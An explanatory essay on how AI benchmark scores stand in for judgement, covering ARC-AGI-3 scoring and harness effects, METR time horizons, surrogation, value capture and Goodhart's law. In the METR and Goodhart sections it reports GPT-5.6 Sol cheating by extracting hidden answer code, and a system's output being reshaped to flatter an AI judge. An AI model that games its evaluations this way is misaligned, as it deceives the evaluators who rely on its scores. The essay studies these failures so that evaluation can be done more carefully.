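# How AI benchmark scores displace judgement, and how to keep them as aids to thinking

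## What is a benchmark, and what judgement is already inside its score?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. As in a school examination, everyone gets the same tasks and is marked by the same rule, and the result is a number. AI companies publish these numbers when they announce a model, and journalists and researchers cite them as evidence of how fast the field is moving. People made a series of decisions to produce each score, even though it looks like a thermometer reading. Many of those decisions called for judgement, which means weighing evidence and reasons when no fixed rule settles the matter.

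In September 2026, for example, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. ARC Prize is a foundation that builds tests of general intelligence for machines, and ARC-AGI-3 is its third benchmark. Several steps lead from the question behind the score to the percentage, and somebody made a choice at each.

### From a question to 62.7%

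The foundation wants to know how far present AI systems are from human-level general intelligence. Nobody can test that directly, so *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, narrows the question to "agentic intelligence". This is the test's construct, the property its designers want to measure. To show it, a player in an unfamiliar setting must explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. The foundation also chose to treat more efficient players as more intelligent. Efficiency could mean using little data, time or computation, or taking little risk. The foundation reduced all of these to one count, the number of moves a player makes, a choice the paper itself calls an "opinionated decision".

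The number of moves is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the construct. Reasoning between moves, however long, does not lower the score. Astra's run cost about $26,000, and a run with the same moves at a hundredth of the price would have earned the same 62.7%. ARC Prize reports cost on a separate axis of its chart.

An in-house studio then built the tasks, 135 small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, with no instructions for the player. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that knowledge of the world would not help. They tried each game on about ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished it.

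The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games depends on that filter. The statement is true of each game separately, but we can infer little from it about how any one person would do. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* records that all ten testers of one public game finished it, while two of fourteen finished another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the logs are public and anyone can redo the calculation.

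The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration and held back the other 110 to guard against contamination, which occurs when test items or their answers appear in a model's training data. The 62.7% comes from 55 of the private games.

A language model needs other software to show it a game's grid, pass on its moves and determine what it remembers. This software is called the harness, and it includes the prompts, tools, memory and limits on time or cost used in a test. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and leaves the model to write down anything it will need later.

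Next, the foundation had to turn moves into marks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the rule for each level of a game:

level score = (human baseline moves ÷ the system's moves)²

The baseline is the median number of moves among the people who finished that level. A system that matches it earns 100%, one that needs twice as many moves earns 25%, and one that needs ten times as many earns 1%. The designers squared the ratio of the baseline to the system's moves because they thought half marks for twice the moves would be too generous. A system that beats the baseline can earn at most 115% for a level. Later levels count for more because the early ones are easy, so in a five-level game the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the fifth.

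Two imaginary systems show how much this formula depends on opinion. Suppose one completes all five levels but takes twice as many moves as a human on each. It scores 25% for the game. Another completes the first four levels in the same number of moves as a human but never finishes the fifth. It scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 15, or 66.7%. A reader who cares most about finishing would rank the first system higher, and no fact about either system would prove that reader wrong.

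The foundation has revised the rule once. The baseline was originally the second-best human performance, and after the launch the foundation found that this let one unlucky early choice determine a player's score on a level. It changed the baseline to the median human performance and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. These changes added about half a percentage point to scores.

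The foundation then takes a plain average over the games, so a system that masters half of them and fails at the rest can tie with one that is mediocre at all of them. Finally, it posts the average on a leaderboard, a public table that ranks systems by score, where Astra's 62.7% appears beside the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

### One model, two harnesses

On the day that ARC Prize published 62.7%, it also published 99.9%. The model, the private games and the scoring rule were the same. The second figure came from what ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter harness, which uses two features that OpenAI built for its own models. One keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. The other, compaction, condenses a long history so that the model can go on using it. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model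 reasons before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored far higher in the Provider Adapter harness with effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The right-hand column also shows saturation, where top systems score so close to the ceiling that a benchmark no longer separates them. The "max" and "low" settings are 45 points apart in the left-hand column but less than one point apart in the right-hand one.

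OpenAI had seen the same effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% on the public games in the foundation's official harness. Its researchers looked at the model's attempts and found that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and, once the history passed 175,000 characters, also dropped the oldest messages. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, the score rose to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

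ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which harness is the right one. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it puts every company's model under equal conditions, and it believes that a future general intelligence should manage with its own notes. OpenAI answers that tests should use the settings its customers use. With an elaborate harness, a score can reflect the intelligence of the engineers who wrote the harness. When ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, one harness took Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. This concern applies much less to the Provider Adapter, whose two features are general-purpose ones for managing memory. The 99.9% figure is probably more informative for somebody choosing a product to build on, and the 62.7% figure for somebody comparing rival companies'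 models. ARC Prize now reports both, each with its label.

Such differences also appear outside puzzle games. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each a real fault report from an open-source Python project, and a model solves one when its repair passes a suite of automatic tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that changing the harness alone moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by up to 15. Differences that large often exceed the gaps between neighbours on a leaderboard. The number of problems also varies. OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 for two of its models because of technical trouble, while Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives 484 for the organisation's own runs and now marks the benchmark "Flawed".

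Epoch AI also compared the companies that host openly available models and sell access to them. It put the same science questions to the same models through different hosts, and every model's score varied by host. Some hosts cut answers short. Others rejected requests because too many had arrived, and Epoch AI counted those as wrong answers for the purpose of the experiment, so a model could lose marks because of its host. The wording of the prompt mattered less. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 multiple-choice questions, different prompts and sampling settings gave one model averages between 74% and 80%, which is within the noise for so short a test.

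Not every change of harness matters, though. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do without help, compared its own simple harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's harness in 50.7% of random redraws of the data, about what chance would produce, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%. METR had expected critics to say that the commercial products would do better. It tested just two models, on tasks without a human user, whereas companies build these products for people who check in on the work. Still, the result rules out any general rule that a more polished harness adds points, so someone has to run the comparison for the model and tasks in question.

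### What counts as a success

Even after choosing the model, the tasks and the harness, an evaluator has to decide what counts as solving a task. In June 2026, that decision changed a measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of more than twenty.

The measurement was a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the idea, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success for each human duration. The chance falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the duration at which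 it reaches 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

The human times already involve judgement. One of the original work's main authors, writing for METR (2026), notes that METR uses the geometric mean of these times, and that the arithmetic mean would have made the averages about 25% longer. Top engineers would have been faster than the professionals METR timed. METR also leaves failed human attempts out of the averages, which would be longer if those attempts were counted.

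METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR uses automatic searches to flag such behaviour, and human reviewers then check the flagged runs using the transcript, the full record of what a model wrote and did during a test.

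METR then had to decide how to treat the runs in which it had found cheating. Its standard practice is to count them as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because this left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

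None of the three treatments is obviously correct. When a model steals the answer, we don't learn whether it could have done the work, so 270 hours is surely too high as a measure of programming skill, and 11.3 hours may well be too low. METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust, and its tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours. METR instead relied mainly on the benchmark scores OpenAI had shared with it and the long-run trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, although METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result.

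### When a score displaces judgement

METR's handling of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that people can still think carefully when a score is unreliable. Astra's score was reported with less care. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a comparison that spread widely after the launch, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and acknowledges that the outlet had printed it too. Astra's figure came from the Provider Adapter harness and Sol's from the Standard one. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large gain. Reporters were right that Astra scored higher, but they overstated the gap because their headlines left out a decision about memory settings that was visible in ARC Prize's table.

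This suggests a testable thesis that a score contains earlier judgements, and that it displaces judgement when people forget those and make no new ones. Both conditions must hold, so if a programmer has never heard of level weights but tries Astra on her own work before relying on it, the score hasn't displaced her judgement. The thesis would be much less interesting if people who use scores mostly kept the limits in mind, or if fresh judgement was usually worse than the score it corrected.

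People use scores to decide what to study, what to believe about a system, and what to do with it, and a score can displace judgement in each case. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) calls benchmarks the "rulers" of AI in both senses of the word, since they measure the field and also govern it, and a laboratory may take up a problem because it has a leaderboard. A reader may take a score of 99.9% as proof of general intelligence, although ARC Prize itself says it is not claiming this. A company may release a model, or a customer may buy one, because its score has passed a threshold. The same score can serve one of these purposes well and another badly. ARC-AGI-3 may have been an excellent guide to what researchers should work on in the spring of 2026, but a hospital could learn very little from it about whether to give Astra access to its records.

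## Why do people let a score stand in for the question behind it?

The figures of 99.9% and 7.8% were both accurate, and the journalists who printed them side by side probably had no wish to mislead. People often let a number stand in for a question without gaming the number or acting in bad faith. Accountants, historians and philosophers have tried to explain why, and four of their explanations bear on AI benchmarks. These explanations make different predictions, and some have much better evidence than others.

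Three people each have a benchmark score to help them make a decision. A reviewer must recommend whether a conference should accept a paper on a new training method. A manager at an AI laboratory must choose which of two versions of a model her team will develop further. A buyer at a hospital must pick software that summarises patients' notes. In each case, the score gives at most part of the answer.

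### Mistaking the measure for the goal

Companies cannot directly observe some of their goals, such as customer satisfaction, so they rely on measures such as survey scores. Some managers then come to think that the score is customer satisfaction. Accounting researchers use the term surrogation for treating a measure as if it were the construct it stands for. *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) gives the example of auditors who follow a set programme of checks and can easily mistake completing it for doing a good audit, although the programme is only the minimum.

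Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, named the effect surrogation. In their two experiments, it was more common among people whose pay depended on one measure of a company's goal than among people whose pay depended on several measures of the same goal. They propose that surrogation happens through attribute substitution, an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick. When a question is hard, people often answer an easier one without noticing. This happens if the hard question has no accessible answer, the easier one does, and the person doesn't consciously reject the swap. Researchers build benchmarks because the real question is hard, and they publish the results as a single figure, so benchmarks almost always meet the first two conditions.

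Surrogation persisted when Choi and colleagues removed the incentive, and also when they changed it so that maximising the measure meant giving up money. This suggests that participants weren't just pursuing the money while fully understanding the difference between the measure and what it stood for.

The same researchers looked for a remedy in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013). They found that managers surrogated less when they had chosen the company's strategy themselves. They were surprised that deliberating about the strategy without choosing it made no detectable difference. If this carries over to AI, a laboratory may gain little from discussing what a benchmark means when somebody else has already decided what the model is for.

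Akinyele tested whether an organisation's culture affects surrogation. He had 80 online workers play managers in a short invented case, and varied the culture they read about and how he paid them. Workers paid for performance surrogated more than those on fixed pay, but a culture of control produced no more surrogation than a culture of flexibility. With 80 people spread over four conditions, he could easily have missed a modest effect of culture.

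Pay isn't necessary for surrogation, either. *Surrogation*, a later paper on measurement and mental effort, reports that the mere presence of a measure is enough. This matters for AI because most people who read benchmark scores earn nothing from them. The paper also supports the idea that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the goal apart. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* adds evidence from brain scans, in which greater brain activity and longer response times were associated with less surrogation. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that making a hurried reviewer slow down would help. Jeremiah Bentley, another accounting researcher, ran a more direct test. He let people write explanations of their decisions and found that they surrogated less.

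Suppose the laboratory manager's bonus depends on a coding benchmark. One version of the model scores two points higher, but the engineers who have tried both prefer the other. Surrogation would lead her to choose the higher-scoring version and sincerely believe that it writes better code. She should be less likely to do so if her bonus depends on several benchmarks, or if she chose the model's purpose herself. The reviewer and the buyer have no bonus, but they will probably make the same mistake to some degree, especially when they are short of time.

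### Defending a decision to people who distrust you

Surrogation could happen to someone who never has to explain a decision, but the historian Theodore Porter studied people who must explain theirs to outsiders. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), he attributes much of the prestige of numbers to distrust, and questions the usual explanation that it comes from their success in the natural sciences. When outsiders doubt the experts, a rule that anyone can apply looks more impartial than an expert's opinion.

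One of his main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which helped decide which dams and waterways the government should pay for. Surfing Complexity's *Book review trust in numbers* (2024) recounts that political pressure was too strong for anyone simply to defer to the engineers. The Corps settled on cost-benefit analysis, and a project needed a return above 1.0 to go ahead. People then fought over what to count as a benefit and how to classify costs, and the assessments changed with the politics. The engineers still had to use judgement, but they now used it to choose the inputs of a ratio, much as ARC Prize used judgement to set the weights for each level of a game.

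Experts do not always welcome such rules. In Triple Canopy's interview *The Greatest Number*, Porter describes professionals who would have used their expertise flexibly, and made exceptions where they seemed necessary, if sceptical outsiders had not been watching. In *Culture of Objectivity*, Porter (1996) calls quantification a "technology of distance". He argues that unwritten know-how works best in close-knit groups, while explicit and impersonal reasoning suits audiences far outside them.

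On this account, we would expect people to rely on scores most when they face a distrustful audience, and they may do so knowing exactly how limited the scores are. The reviewer may find a paper's examples unconvincing but write that the method failed to beat the best published result, because the authors will find that harder to dispute. The manager can tell her own team that a model "feels better" and ask them to try it, but she will probably bring a chart when she asks executives for more computing power. The hospital's buyer distrusts salespeople, and an independent score offers some protection against a vendor's rehearsed demonstration. It also protects the buyer if the software fails and an auditor asks why the hospital bought it.

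The remedies also differ. A reminder that a score is not the same as an ability may help someone who has confused the two, but it would do nothing for a reviewer who already knows the difference and needs a reason that her critics will accept.

### Taking over somebody else's values

The Corps's engineers could obey the ratio and still hold their own view of what made a good dam. C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, is concerned with people whose own aims change. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes people or groups whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. They enter a setting, often an institution, that offers a simplified and usually quantified version of those values. Value capture occurs when they adopt that version unchanged and let it dominate their reasoning.

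Nguyen opens with a couple on holiday in Europe who would not go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps for their fitness trackers. His main evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied American law schools after the magazine *US News and World Report* began to rank them. Before the ranking, students read about the schools, visited them and thought about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Afterwards, most just tried to get into the highest-ranked school that would take them. Schools that had served a local community or trained activists fell in the ranking if they kept to those missions, then lost donations and applicants, and most eventually gave the missions up.

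The schools were under financial pressure, so their behaviour may show only that they responded to incentives. Nguyen grants this and relies instead on the students, most of whom cared about the ranking itself, according to Espeland and Sauder. The evidence on the students comes from their online discussions, which are a weak guide to motive, since students could care about a ranking because employers do. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, is a clearer case. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry found that governments worked hard to climb the index although no concrete reward depended on it.

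People can use a metric without value capture. Someone who wants to feel healthier can aim for a daily number of steps, check after a few months whether she does feel healthier, and drop the target if she doesn't. Nguyen calls this the controlled use of a proxy. He contrasts it with "application capture", in which people still describe their values in the old words but use the metric to judge whether they are living up to them. For example, an academic may always say that she cares about truth but judge every article she writes by its citations.

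Nguyen offers two reasons why metrics are so attractive. People tend to believe what they can process easily, and numbers are easy to process. Metrics also bring some of the pleasure of games, where everybody knows the goal and how well they are doing. His book *The Score* (2026) develops the comparison, arguing, in Publishers Weekly's summary, that score-keeping encourages creativity in games but leads to rigid policies and distorted values in institutions. 99% Invisible's *The Score* recounts how Nguyen nearly left philosophy after ten years because he was so bored with what he was writing, then recovered by ignoring the metrics and following his curiosity.

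A manager can therefore fall to value capture even when she understands what a benchmark measures. Her team may have set out to build a model that doctors could rely on, but after two years of weekly meetings about a leaderboard, they may want a higher place on it instead. She would still agree, if asked, that the score and the original aim are different. The reviewer may have entered the field out of curiosity and now find a paper interesting only if it sets a record. The hospital's buyer doesn't follow the leaderboard from week to week, but if the hospital has never worked out what it wants from the software, she may adopt the list of tests in a vendor's brochure as the answer. Nguyen counts such shortcuts as value capture too.

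### What survives the journey

Even when people are neither confused nor distrustful, numbers are useful because people can pass them on to readers who know little about where they came from. Christianity Today's *Why We Trust Numbers More Than People* (1997), a review of Porter's book, attributes the success of quantification to this ability to overcome distance.

Nguyen borrows an example from Porter. The English once measured land in hides, where one hide was enough land to support an average family. A hide was small in a fertile valley and large on poor soil, so only people who knew the area could say how big it was. An acre is the same size everywhere. A distant official can add up acres without knowing the soil, but he can't tell from the total how many families the land will support.

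A transcript of a model at work resembles the hide in this respect. A doctor would learn a great deal from a transcript in which the model's summary left out a patient's allergy, but a finance director might not see the problem. Both can read and repeat "62.7%". If portability is the main reason people rely on scores, they should rely on them more when more people stand between whoever ran the test and whoever makes the decision, and the caveats should disappear early. This happened with the Human Development Index. Its committee published it with a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification, but according to Merry, readers largely ignored the report.

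Peer reviewers are fairly close to the evidence, but a conference chair who has to compare many papers can't study the examples in each. A chart with one bar taller than the rest gives everyone a reason they can state in a sentence. Porter notes that some fields treat a result as meaningless until it has passed a statistical test. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn, who study the inner workings of neural networks at Anthropic, have raised a related worry about summary statistics in their own field. The laboratory manager is closest to the raw evidence and should depend least on a score, but that changes when she has to report to someone three levels above her. The hospital's buyer is usually furthest from the evidence.

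Letting a community design its own measures would not solve the problem. Nguyen once took part in an effort to defend the humanities at his university. He and his colleagues would have liked to promote creative work, but they needed targets that a changing group of representatives could track for years. They chose 5% more posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour among the faculty, and left out creativity because they had no way to count it. AI researchers who design a benchmark together, even with the best intentions, face the same pressure to choose what they can count.

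### How well the evidence supports each account

Surrogation is the best supported of the four explanations, because researchers have produced the effect in experiments and weakened it by changing the conditions. But those experiments concern business decisions, and Akinyele's participants were paid a few dollars to play the role of managers. Porter's historical evidence shows in detail how particular officials came to rely on numbers, but he can't test whether the Corps's disputes would have gone differently if Congress had trusted it more. Nguyen's work is mainly conceptual, and he relies on other people's fieldwork for the claim that value capture is common. The argument from portability is the most obviously plausible of the four, but it rests on illustrations, and nobody has measured how quickly caveats disappear as an AI score passes from reader to reader.

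There also seems to be no published experiment that tests any of these accounts on AI researchers, who may be unusual. *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025) points out that almost any machine learning system has to learn through a proxy. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next fragment of a text, and its success at this stands in for a grasp of the language. People who work with proxies every day might notice the gap between a score and an ability sooner than others, or they might equally have stopped worrying about it. The paper leans towards the second possibility, arguing that this kind of narrow optimisation helps explain why people so often oversell AI systems.

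We should be able to tell these explanations apart. Suppose the laboratory manager decides alone, with no bonus and nobody to persuade, and has both the scores and the transcripts. If distrust or portability explains her usual reliance on the score, she should now turn to the transcripts. If she still relies on the score, surrogation or value capture is more likely. Suppose she then learns that the benchmark has a serious fault. If she had merely confused the score with the ability, she should change her mind, but if value capture is the cause, she would still want the number to go up.

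Until somebody runs such a test, distrust and portability seem the better guesses for peer review and purchasing, where people have to justify their decisions to others. Surrogation and value capture fit laboratories better, where staff see the same few numbers every week.

### The case for the stand-in

Measurement is meant to simplify. A score that kept every detail of a model's behaviour would be as long as the transcripts, and nobody could use it to compare twenty models. The historian Jerry Muller, who popularised the term "metric fixation" in *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), accepts this but objects to excessive and inappropriate measurement.

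MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* rejects even that complaint. It argues that organisations suffer because their leaders take metrics too lightly, and that at companies such as Google, Amazon and Alibaba the performance indicators are the strategy. This is weak evidence, because the article names successful companies and leaves out those that fixated on their metrics and failed. It also quotes Alibaba's chief executive, who warned that the company would be finished if it lived for its indicators. A field study by Jeff Reinking and colleagues supports the argument somewhat better. It found that executives sometimes design dashboards so that the managers below them will treat the measures as the strategy, and that those managers believe this improves performance. But the study covered only 27 managers, and it reports their belief that performance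 improved rather than a measurement of it.

A stronger argument is that shared numbers make disagreements easier to resolve. ARC Prize and OpenAI disagreed about the right harness for GPT-6 Astra, but because they shared the games and the scoring rule, both could trace the gap in the model's scores to memory settings. If each had offered only its impression of the model, they might never have found out what they disagreed about. Experts who work without public numbers can also go uncorrected. Issues in Science and Technology's *In Numbers We Trust* contrasts America's open, quantitative style of regulation with Britain's, which was closed and informal. It blames the "mad cow" epidemic largely on a complacent British government, which had not even set up a database of affected cattle. Simple formulas have also done at least as well as experts in many fields.

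Nguyen accepts much of this. He thinks that precise, shared targets are worth their drawbacks for some large joint efforts, such as raising vaccination rates, and that people need simple proxies in daily life. Proxies become a problem when nobody checks them against the goal any more.

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) states exactly what such a check would have to establish. Suppose researchers want to know how a change *a* to a model affects an outcome *y*, given a training recipe ψ, and they study a substitute change *a′* instead. The substitute is valid only if the effect, τ, is the same:

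τ(*a*, *y*; ψ) = τ(*a′*, *y*; ψ)

According to the paper, a substitute outcome, such as a benchmark score, must also leave the causal question unchanged. If the laboratory manager's two versions differ only in how long they trained, a coding benchmark may rank them correctly. If one also practised on problems that closely resemble the test, its score may rise by ten points while its usefulness to programmers hardly changes. To check for this, the hospital's buyer can ask whether doctors have found fewer mistakes in summaries from software that scored higher on the benchmark.

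## What happens to a measure when people or models are selected by it?

If the laboratory manager tests many versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score, that version will probably do worse in use than its score suggests, even if she knows exactly what the benchmark measures and has no bonus that depends on it. The gap can grow when the people or models being tested start working towards the score. Both effects are covered by Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target.

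### Where the idea came from

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone tries to use it for control. Economists had noticed that the amount of money in circulation moved together with spending and prices, and governments hoped to steer the economy by controlling the money supply. The pattern came from the habits of banks and their customers, who could change them in response to the policy.

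The American psychologist Donald Campbell had already reached a similar idea, and Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits the two men with noticing the problem independently. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort whatever it was meant to monitor. Campbell applied this to schools, where he thought achievement tests could be good indicators while teachers aimed at general competence, but lost this value and damaged the teaching when the scores became the goal.

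Most people quote Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote that sentence in a 1997 article about audits of British universities, drawing on a similar one by Keith Hoskin. Her wording allows no exceptions, which makes it much stronger than Goodhart's original statement that regularities "tend to" collapse.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to AI benchmarks, arguing that a benchmark's correlation with ability weakens when developers train on public data that includes its questions, report results selectively, or tune a model to please its raters. All three probably happen, but they work differently. New questions would reduce the benefit of leaked answers, but would not stop raters from preferring a confident tone.

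### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms that can break the relationship between a goal and its proxy.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because every imperfect proxy contains some error, so selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. A laboratory that tests 100 saved versions of a model and releases the top scorer will usually get a good version whose score was also raised by luck.

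Extremal Goodhart occurs when the proxy follows the goal in the ordinary range but not at the extremes. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Similarly, METR's tasks give unreliable time-horizon results above 16 hours. Selection can also push answers out of the ordinary range. If longer answers are usually better, a judge may learn to reward length, and a model optimising for the judge's approval will eventually pad its answers.

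Causal Goodhart occurs when somebody intervenes on a measure, or on something connected to it, without moving the goal. For example, a teacher can change her pupils' grades without teaching them anything. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a case in which one model judged the explanations given by a working AI system. An edit to the system's instructions led it to adopt vocabulary that the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

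Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. For example, a company that knows customers choose models by leaderboard rank can publish only the results that make its model look good. The second party can also be the model being tested, as when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks.

These categories overlap, and not everyone accepts them. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is historically fair, because Goodhart was describing people who change their behaviour, while a model can get a lucky score even if nobody knew about the test beforehand. But every imperfect test has regressional error, and we can calculate its effect.

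### Picking the best of a hundred

Suppose a laboratory has 100 systems. Each has a true ability, *A*, that nobody can see, and a score, *S*, that equals its ability plus an error:

*S* = *A* + *E*

Suppose ability and error are independent and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An average system then has an ability of 0, and half the systems score above their ability. The laboratory picks the system with the highest score.

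The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 values drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 averages about 2.51, so the highest of the 100 scores averages about 1.41 × 2.51, or 3.55.

Ability and error have the same distribution and contribute equally to the score, so on average each accounts for half of the winner's 3.55. The winner's expected ability is therefore about 1.77. If the laboratory could see ability directly, it would pick a system with an expected ability of 2.51.

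The winning score thus overstates the winner's ability by 1.77 on average, even though the test has no bias and nobody has cheated. Because the laboratory sometimes picks the wrong system, the winner's ability is also about 0.73 lower, on average, than that of the best system. Yet a system picked at random would have an expected ability of 0, so selecting by score still gives about 71% of the gain from always picking the best system.

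For normal distributions with any means and variances, the expected ability of a system with score *s* is:

E[*A* | *S* = *s*] = mean(*A*) + [Var(*A*) ÷ (Var(*A*) + Var(*E*))] × (*s* − mean(*A*) − mean(*E*))

The fraction in square brackets is the share of the variation in scores that comes from ability. In the example it is one half. Now let both means be 0 again and write *m* for the expected largest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, so that *m* is 2.51 when *n* is 100. Then the winner of *n* systems has:

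expected score = *m* × √(Var(*A*) + Var(*E*))

expected ability = *m* × Var(*A*) ÷ √(Var(*A*) + Var(*E*))

The gap between them is *m* × Var(*E*) ÷ √(Var(*A*) + Var(*E*)), which grows with the number of candidates and with the noise. With the variance of ability held at 1, the formulas give these results:

| Systems tested | Variance of error | Expected winning score | Winner's expected ability | Gap |
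|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 4 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Among the laboratories that test 100 systems, the one with the noisiest test gets the highest winning score but the least able winner. Testing more systems, such as 1,000 instead of 100, makes the winning score overstate the winner's ability by more, but it also finds a more able winner.

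Manheim and Garrabrant write that regressional Goodhart cannot be avoided, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind to beat, since we can "just use Bayes". In practice, this means moving each score towards the average by the fraction in the formula. The two claims are compatible because the laboratory can work out that a score of 3.55 implies an expected ability of about 1.77, but it can't work out which system was actually the best. If all the scores are equally noisy, the correction doesn't change the ranking. It can change the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. For example, a system that scores 3.0 on a short test with an error variance of 1 has an expected ability of 1.5, while one that scores 2.5 on a longer test with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected ability of 2.0.

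The same model shows why scores are a weaker guide to ability at the top of a leaderboard. The correlation between score and ability is 0.71 across all the systems in the original example, but only 0.38 among the top tenth by score. This is because the top systems differ less in their scores, and luck explains more of the differences that remain.

### When errors can be enormous

Normal errors are almost never huge, but a benchmark can go wrong in bigger ways. Suppose that one system in 200 saw the test answers in training, which adds 10 points to its score and nothing to its ability. If everything else stays as it was, with an error variance of 1, the results are roughly these:

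| Systems tested | Expected winning score | Winner's expected ability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 6.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 0.8 |

If a laboratory tests ten systems, probably none of them will be contaminated. If it tests 1,000, several almost certainly will be, and one of those will get the top score. The winner among 1,000 systems will have a higher score than the winner among 100, but less ability.

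In this example the extra points stop at 10, so a laboratory with a vast number of candidates would end up choosing the best of many contaminated systems, and ability would rise again. There is no such recovery if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are rare but not nearly as rare as under a normal distribution. When a score is extremely high, the likeliest explanation is then a single giant error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the error is independent of ability and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected ability of systems that score above a threshold *t* falls back to the average of all systems as *t* rises:

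E[*A* | *S* ≥ *t*] → E[*A*]

In the limit, a laboratory that selects this hard would do no better than choosing at random. But if the errors are independent and light-tailed enough, and ability has no upper limit, expected ability rises without limit as selection gets harder.

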